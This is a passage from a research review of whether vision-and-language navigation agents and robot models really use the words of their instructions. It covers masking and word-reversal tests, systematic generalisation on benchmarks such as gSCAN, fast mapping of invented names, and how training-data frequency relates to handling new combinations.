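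Zhu and colleagues then restored the instructions and covered the mentioned objects in the photographs. Success fell by 5% to 24% of its original level, depending on the model, and covering random objects reduced it almost as much. They therefore doubted that the models reliably matched words to objects. The result is not conclusive, since a bathroom may still be recognisable with its sink covered. Flipping some of the photographs horizontally, so that left became right, reduced success by 30% to 59%, so the models were evidently relying on directions a good deal.

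Later masking experiments produced different results. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) found in *Which way is 'right'?* that certain leading models relied only on the nouns. Zhu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for models navigating outdoors, which depended heavily on direction words and made little use of objects.

The results of masking also depend on whether words are masked during training or only during testing. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) describes an experiment that masked direction words in both. Performance fell but remained high, probably because the model learned to infer the missing directions from the rest of the instruction. This kind of experiment tests whether a model can learn to navigate without the words. Masking them only during testing measures how much a trained model depends on them, though part of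 the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input.

### Altered instructions for current models

More recent systems raise the same problem. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested four navigators built on general-purpose vision-and-language models. They deleted one, three or five words at a time from the instructions and compared the movements each model predicted before and after. The deletions left the predicted movements unchanged in 48% of the samples for AwareVLN, one of the more successful navigators, but in only 3% for NaVILA, which has a lower success rate. Across the four models, the researchers found no clear relation between sensitivity to the input and success.

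When AwareVLN moves the same way despite missing words, the reason is hard to determine. It may have inferred the words from context, as a person could, or it may not have needed them, for instance in a hallway with only one way to go.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes the same uncertainty about OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm. Changing its instructions barely affected its performance. The model might have handled new wording well, matched a few keywords, or made little use of the instructions.

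A nonsense instruction is a better test because nobody could work out the task from it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gave a robot arm meaningless characters instead of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket, and the arm carried out the usual task anyway. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing normally stood. The model had apparently memorised what to do in that scene.

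AwareVLN uses its instructions to some extent. In *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AwareVLN on 174 routes with only the final part of each instruction. Its success rate fell from 62.4% to 35.3%, so the earlier parts had helped. The remaining successes could also have depended on language, because a final phrase such as "wait by the moose antlers" may be enough to find the destination by searching.

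### What the GPT-6 Astra routes can and cannot establish

Researchers can also compare the route with the instruction. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 244 times over three runs of the same 100 tasks. Dai and colleagues found that about 9% of these successes matched the reference path poorly, with an nDTW below 0.5.

A poor match doesn't always mean the model misunderstood. In one of these successes, GPT-6 Astra turned back from the wrong bedroom, which is evidence that it was checking the order of the rooms against the instruction.

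Closely matching the reference route doesn't prove understanding either. The reference routes in Room-to-Room are the shortest paths to their goals, so an agent that recognised the destination from a distance and walked straight there could match the route almost perfectly without using any of the directions along the way.

The scores for different types of instruction have a similar weakness. The success rate was 95.2% (40 of 42 attempts) for instructions that identified a place by its order, such as "the second room", and 74.4% (29 of 39) for those that used a landmark. Each task was attempted three times, so nine of the ten landmark failures could have come from three tasks that failed in every run for some unrelated reason. Average nDTW was almost the same for the two groups, at 0.76 and 0.74.

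Even with many more tasks, these scores would not measure how well the model understood "second" or "behind", because each score covers a whole route and most instructions contain several phrases. The model might choose the second room correctly, then get stuck in a doorway and fail. It might also misinterpret "behind the sofa" and still succeed, since the places in front of and behind a sofa can both be within 3 metres of the goal. Dai and colleagues make the same point about whole-task scores.

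The model's account of its own route is not a reliable check. On one route, GPT-6 Astra came within 3 metres of the goal but kept going and stopped 12.3 metres away from it, reporting a fire extinguisher beside a doorway.

### Changing the words and checking the next move

To test a single phrase, researchers need to look at the moment when it should affect what the agent does. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) guided an agent along part of a route and then added a short instruction, such as "Turn right and walk forward". They used only places with at least one path in the named direction and at least two in other directions. Keeping everything before that point the same, they compared the agent's probabilities for its next move with and without the added instruction.

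In these tests, HAMT, a leading navigation model at the time, stopped about 65% of the time when given no further instruction. When told to go in a particular direction, it stopped only about 19% of the time and usually favoured that direction, although it still tended somewhat to go straight ahead. Instructions to approach a particular object or room had only a modest effect. Models that did better on these tests also tended to complete more whole routes, so success rates give some information about individual skills.

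A system can reach the right place without having understood the words. Peng and colleagues took 82 routes that began with a turn and changed only "left" to "right", or "right" to "left", in the first instruction. They tested AwareVLN, an older system called CA-Nav, and their own system.

| System | Success with original instruction | Took the original turn, original word | Took the original turn, reversed word |
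|---|---|---|---|
| AwareVLN | 64.6% | 91.5% | 54.9% |
| The researchers' own | 28.6% | 82.9% | 22.0% |
| CA-Nav | 25.6% | 64.6% | 67.1% |

CA-Nav took the original turn about equally often whether or not the word was changed. AwareVLN was by far the best at reaching the goal, but after the word was changed, it still took the original turn more than half the time and reached the original destination on 46.3% of the routes. The researchers' own system responded much more to the word but navigated far worse.

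This test is somewhat unfair to AwareVLN, because the altered instructions can contradict themselves. If the instruction is now to turn left and then climb the stairs, but the stairs are visible on the right, a sensible person might assume that "left" was a mistake.

In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided such contradictions by pairing existing routes that share a stretch and then fork. They brought each model to the fork with the same history and gave it one of two instructions. Both began with the same description of the route so far but ended with directions for different branches. The correct actions always differed within the next four steps, so a model that produced the same four actions for both instructions was wrong for at least one of them.

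A model could also change its actions without choosing the right ones, so the researchers checked whether the correct actions for each branch became more likely under the instruction for that branch. If the instructions had only random effects, this would happen for both branches about 25% of the time. The table shows the results of 3,252 such comparisons and each model's usual success rate on the continuous version of Room-Across-Room.

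| Model | Usual success rate | Same actions for both instructions | Correct actions became more likely for both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate but responded far less to the instructions than the other three models did. Those three usually responded correctly, but not reliably. When the two instructions called for opposite turns, StreamVLN still produced the same actions for both 26.7% of the time.

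These pairs differ in all of their remaining directions, so they can't show which words a model used. Joining text from two routes can also produce awkward instructions. The most informative pairs would differ in a single word and make sense in both versions. For example, at a junction with a door on each side, an agent could receive "turn left and stop at the door" on one attempt and "turn right and stop at the door" on the other. An agent that always turned left would follow half of these instructions correctly, but never both in a pair.

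The same approach works for the names of objects. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) presents a test in which a robot arm receives a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. The test records whether the gripper touches the named object separately from whether the robot completes the task, so a robot that reaches for the right bottle and then drops it still gets credit for finding what the word refers to.

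## How far does learned language extend to new words and new combinations?

An agent that responds to every word of a familiar instruction may still fail on an unfamiliar one. Tests differ in what they make unfamiliar:

| What is new | Example | An early test |
|---|---|---|
| An example of a known thing | A dog of another breed | Roy's DESCRIBER, on new pictures of rectangles |
| A place | A building the agent has never entered | Chen and Mooney's third maze |
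| A combination of known words | "Red ladder", after "red" and "ladder" | The football parsers, on events missing from their training matches |
| A word | "Dax", for an unfamiliar object | Siskind's algorithm, which could learn most later words from one or two uses |
| A language | Korean after English | The Korean sportscaster |

Early researchers mostly tested their programs on new examples and in new places. The Korean test differs from the others because the programs learned Korean from scratch, using nothing they had learned from English.

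### What a grammar gets by design

A program with a grammar can handle many new combinations once it knows the parts. WASP, the football program that translated between English and formulas, could learn one rule linking "PLAYER passes to PLAYER" to pass(PLAYER, PLAYER). With that rule and names for all 22 players, it could interpret any of the 220 possible passes between teammates, even if few of them occurred in training.

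A grammar can still fail on new combinations if it stores too much about each whole meaning. Börschinger and colleagues' original grammar learned word order separately for every meaning, and it failed on most new meanings. People also had to decide beforehand what the parts of a meaning were.

A neural network does not start with rules for combining words. After training on red circles and blue squares, it may have learned that "red" is about colour and "square" is about shape, or it may have learned each phrase as a unit. Either would fit the training data, so only a test on a new combination, such as "red square", can show which it learned.

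Systematic generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an example from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

### Red ladders in a simulated room

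In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent that received only a first-person picture and a written instruction. In the simplest task, the agent faced two objects and received a reward of 1 for walking to the correct one and −1 for walking to the other.

With reward alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of attempts. It began to learn when the researchers also trained it on tasks such as predicting the next picture from its own movement, or the words of the instruction from what was in view. These tasks need no labels and let the network learn at every step instead of only at the end of an attempt.

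To test new combinations, the researchers used 40 shapes and 13 colours and held back about a tenth of the pairings, including "red ladder". The agent learned the words separately and in other phrases. In the test, both objects in the room came from held-back pairings, so the agent couldn't find the red ladder by rejecting an object it recognised from training. It succeeded. A version trained only on two-word phrases, and never on "red" or "ladder" alone, also succeeded and needed fewer examples.

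The agent extended some words to new cases better than others. After learning "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes, such as hats and guitars, it applied them almost perfectly to five others. It did less well applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, though still clearly better than chance.

The agent also learned new words faster once it knew some. Hermann and colleagues taught the same 20 object names to three agents. One already knew 20 other names, one knew two, and one knew none. The agent that knew two learned much faster than the one that knew none, mainly because it had already learned to move around and look at objects. The agent that knew 20 learned fastest, even though it had trained for the same number of earlier steps as the agent that knew two, so a larger vocabulary or experience with more objects must also have helped.

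These results are averages over the best five of 16 training settings, so they show that such an agent can learn to combine words, but not how reliably it does so.

### A red square that was never the target

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of combinations in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Their data set, grounded SCAN (gSCAN), uses a small grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A command might be "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The network receives the command and a symbolic description of the grid, and it must produce the whole sequence of actions without a single error to succeed.

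In one test, the target is a red square. Red squares appear in the training grids, but never as the target. Training commands do involve other red objects and squares of other colours, so the network has plenty of evidence about the words "red" and "square".

The first network succeeded on 23.51% of these commands, although it scored 97.69% when only the arrangement of the grid was new. When the command included the words "red square" without a size, it scored 8.48%. An agent that picked an object at random and walked to it correctly would have scored 16.67%.

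Ruis and colleagues also tried adding training examples made by swapping words that occur in similar settings, for instance turning "walk to a red circle" into "walk to a red square". This raised the score on red squares to 78.77%. The method in effect created the missing combination, and it did not help with most of the other tests.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, made more progress by changing the network. Their transformer passes information in both directions between the command and the grid, so its representation of each object can depend on the words, and its representation of each word can depend on the objects.

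| What is new in the test | First network | With added examples | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid | 97.69% | 87.60% | 99.95% |
| A red square as the target | 23.51% | 78.77% | 99.25% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 54.96% | 34.92% | 99.90% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.02% | 33.19% | 99.02% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 92.52% | 85.99% | 99.98% |
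| Combining "while spinning" with "pull" | 22.70% | 11.83% | 22.16% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the two-way connection, the transformer's score on red squares fell to 32.39%. The training data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a network's design can affect how well it combines words.

In the tests that stayed hard, the agent could find what the words referred to but could not produce an unfamiliar pattern of actions. In the "cautiously" test, it ended on the right square 98% of the time but moved there in the wrong way, and in the "spinning" test it did so 88% of the time.

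The same is probably true of the south-west test. In training, the agent had walked south and west, but never in both directions to reach one target. In the test, it often reached the correct row or the correct column, but never both. In Ruis and colleagues' experiment, the network's attention was on the right square, yet the agent typically walked all the way west and then failed to turn. Training on 50 examples of "cautiously" raised the first network's score on that word only to 4.63%. The same network scored only 2.10% on sequences longer than those in its training data.

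According to *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022), adverbs are harder than objects because adding an adverb to a verb can transform the entire action sequence. An agent that walks cautiously, for example, has to look both ways before every step. The paper proposes dividing the network into parts for perceiving, navigating, interacting with objects and transforming the action sequence. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that this design does well on both adverb tests. However, each part trains separately on its own target outputs, so the designers have again supplied some of the structure that a grammar would provide. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) addresses new directions and longer sequences, which no earlier method had handled successfully.

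Qiu and colleagues then made the commands harder by adding spatial relations, as in "a blue square north of a red circle". On these commands, the two-way connection raised the score for yellow squares as new targets from 10.76% to 49.58%, but it lowered the score for targets north of another object, a relation missing from training, from 86.34% to 59.29%. Success on one kind of new combination therefore does not reliably predict success on another.

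The transformer also needed a lot of data for such a small language. On most tests, its scores dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples. A learner that fully separated "red" from "square" should have needed far fewer examples.

### What makes an agent more systematic

The environment an agent learns in also matters. In their 2019 study, Hill and colleagues kept the network almost unchanged and varied its experience.

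Their agent acted in a simulated 3D room with everyday objects. It learned to find all the objects but to lift only some of them, and could then lift the others almost perfectly when asked. After learning to put some objects on a bed or a tray, it succeeded with new objects more than 90% of the time. These tests were easy in one respect, because lifting took similar movements whatever the object's shape.

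Negation was harder. The agent had to go to the box when told to "find a box", and to the other object in the room when told to find something that was not a box. It learned the positive instructions for every object but the negative ones for only some, and was then tested on negative instructions for the rest.

| What varied | Version | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects used with "not" in training | 6 | 40% |
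| | 40 | 60% |
| | 100 | 78% |
| View in the task of putting objects on a bed | Whole grid from above | 40% |
| | Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 60% |
| | First-person view of a 3D room | 63% |
| Visual experience in the colour and shape task | One still image | 80% |
| | Moving around the room | 100% |

When trained with six objects, the agent scored below the 50% expected from guessing. When told to find something that was not a box, it tended to go to the box. Hill and colleagues suspected that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its training set, which wouldn't help with a new object. With 100 training objects, treating "not" as a word with its own meaning worked better than memorising a separate list of objects for each phrase.

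The comparison of views is informative because the tasks were worded the same way in each. In a view from above, the agent can be anywhere in the picture, so walking to the object on its left looks different from every starting point. Centring the view on the agent makes those situations look alike, and this change accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not bring the same benefit.

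The advantage of moving around is harder to interpret. Richer visual experience probably helped, but it was not the only difference between the two versions. The version with still images had to choose between "left" and "right" and learned from correct answers, while the moving agent learned from rewards and could get closer to the objects.

### A new name from one exposure

All these agents learned their words over thousands or millions of attempts. Children can sometimes attach a name to an object after hearing it once, which psychologists call fast mapping. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to do something similar.

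Each episode begins with three objects in a room. When the agent looks at one, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". Once it has the three names, the objects move to new positions and it receives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The names change at random between episodes, so the agent can't rely on names from earlier episodes and has to learn how to store a new name and use it a moment later.

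Success depended on several things:

- **Memory.** A standard recurrent network averaged 61%, where guessing would give 33%. A transformer and a purpose-built memory, which stores pictures under the words that came with them, both reached 98%.
- **Reconstructing its own input.** All three networks had an extra training task, which was to reconstruct what they had just seen and read. Without it, each of them scored only about 33%.
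- **Variety.** An agent trained with 20 objects could name and pick up entirely new ones almost perfectly. Performance dropped substantially only when the agent had trained with the same three objects throughout.
- **Several views.** The agent did better with new objects when it could recall more than one view of each.

Extending the name to another object of the same kind was harder. After learning a name for one example of a new category, the agent had to pick up a different example. It succeeded about 55% of the time, against 33% by chance. When its training also required this step, it succeeded 88% of the time. The agent could also combine new and old words, as in "put the dax in the box". It did this almost perfectly after practising both lifting and putting with new names. When it had practised only lifting, it was less accurate but still well above chance.

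Before the agent learned new names from one exposure, it had practised learning names for a billion time steps. It also received each name while looking straight at the right object, so it did not have to work out which object the name referred to, the problem Siskind, Yu and Frank studied.

### New names in current models

General-purpose models can learn a new name from a single picture without special training. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how models extend such names. They created pictures of 90 things and gave each thing an invented name. A third were familiar, a third were hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and a third were unlike anything real. The researchers then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts or changing the texture, and asked whether the name still fitted.

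The five models applied invented names most readily to made-up objects and least readily to familiar ones, much as people prefer to give an unfamiliar word to an unfamiliar thing. The models and 30 human participants also agreed that removing parts of an object made a name less suitable, while changing its colour usually made little difference.

But the models extended the names too far. After ten steps of removing an object's parts or distorting its shape, the participants' average rating had fallen below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. In a further test, Tür and colleagues showed one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects. In 30% of cases it gave a rating of 6, which stands for agreement that both could have the same name. The five models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late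 2026, so the newest models may extend names more accurately.

Accuracy on spatial relations is still uneven in a somewhat later model. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 was right 76% of the time on "left of" and 83% on "right of", each with more than 300 examples, and 93% on "in front of". One likely reason is that a model can often guess from general knowledge that a chair is in front of a desk, but it needs the picture to tell which side the lamp is on. Claude's perfect score on "behind" means little because there were only three examples. *Supervise Relations, Not Answers* (2026) also lists left and right among the relations that models still confuse, though the study it cites for this dates from 2023.

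Verbs have received less attention than nouns. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) describes much of the research on grounded words as centred on objects and examines whether models learn words better when they can see what an action changes.

### Robots and the usual place of the apple

New combinations cause the most obvious failures when a model has to turn its understanding into a robot's movements. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions such as "grasp the apple", with five objects on a table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in one of the other two during the test.

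| Small model called SmolVLA | Familiar region | New region for that object |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

The sentence, the apple and the region were all familiar, and only the pairing of object and region was new. The robot must have used its cameras to choose among the three familiar regions, or it could not have reached the right object every time. But it had not learned to look for the apple wherever it might be, and it still partly associated the word "apple" with certain places.

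Placing the objects anywhere on the table reduced success to 2%, and ten times as many demonstrations did not improve it. A larger model, π0.5, improved only from 4% to 6%. Emukpere and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to choosing the wrong object. The results only partly support this, because SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time even with a single object on the table, so much of the difficulty was in finding and grasping objects. The test with new regions is better evidence about language, since the robot could reliably reach the same objects elsewhere.

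A model can also fail when two familiar instructions are combined. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 completed each of two tasks more than 80% of the time and could do them in turn when it received separate instructions. When one instruction contained both, it kept working on the first task and never moved on to the second. A model trained differently, to preserve more of the language ability of the underlying vision-and-language model, completed the sequence.

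Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has since reported better results with a successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). With a person coaching it through the steps, a robot using the model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task new to the robot. The model could also fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. It was trained on data from many robots, failed attempts and videos of people, with detailed labels for what happened and how well it was done. Ai and colleagues regard the results as strong signs that the model can recombine its skills. But a task that is new to the robot may be partly familiar to the model from the videos and internet data.

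### Wider data or better composition?

Models have improved on tests of new combinations, possibly because larger training sets contain so many combinations that few in a test are really new. The models may instead have become better at learning separate parts and putting them together.

Training data can't cover every combination of words. Hermann and colleagues' 13 colours and 40 shapes make 520 pairings, and an instruction that mentions two different pairings, such as "the red ladder next to the blue mug", has 269,880 possible versions. Still, people ask for some combinations much more often than others, and the training data of a model trained on the internet may include most of the common ones.

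The best way to separate the explanations is to check the training data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* for several versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. They searched the training data for 945 kinds of object and selected test pictures whose objects had all appeared in it, but never all together.

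When CLIP had to find the right picture for a caption, it did about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones. Its success depended on how common the separate objects were. The researchers measured this with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object occurs in 10,000 training examples and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 1,000. Another 100 examples of the rare object would raise it to 1,414, while another 100 of the common one would raise it only to 1,005. Rare objects therefore limit how well a model handles new combinations, and more data helps most when it adds examples of those objects.

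This is evidence of a simple kind of composition. To find a picture of a dog and a bicycle, a model only has to detect both, regardless of which is in front. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that matching several objects, each with its own properties, might be less predictable.

The two explanations also overlap, because varied data can teach a network to compose. Hill and colleagues' agent handled "not" much better after training with more objects, but SmolVLA did not improve when it received ten times as many demonstrations with the same five objects. The content of the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. The gSCAN results also show that a better network can achieve far more with the same data, at least for some combinations.

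Experiments can separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes such tests for robots. Each new task differs from a familiar one only in its destination, target object or scene, or in using an object the robot has never handled. Training experiments could similarly keep the number of examples fixed and vary how many different combinations they contain.

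For models whose training data are secret, such as GPT-6 Astra, researchers can create combinations that no training set contains. Both the objects and their names should be new, because a model could replace "dax" with "lamp" if the object were a familiar lamp. A researcher could name two new objects and ask the model to stop at "the dax behind the wug".

Researchers would also need to test the parts separately. Suppose a model identifies both newly named objects correctly 90% of the time, and gets "behind" right 90% of the time with familiar objects. If the errors are independent, it should succeed on about 81% of the combined instructions. A score close to that would mean that combining the parts adds little difficulty, while a much lower score would suggest that the model fails to combine them.
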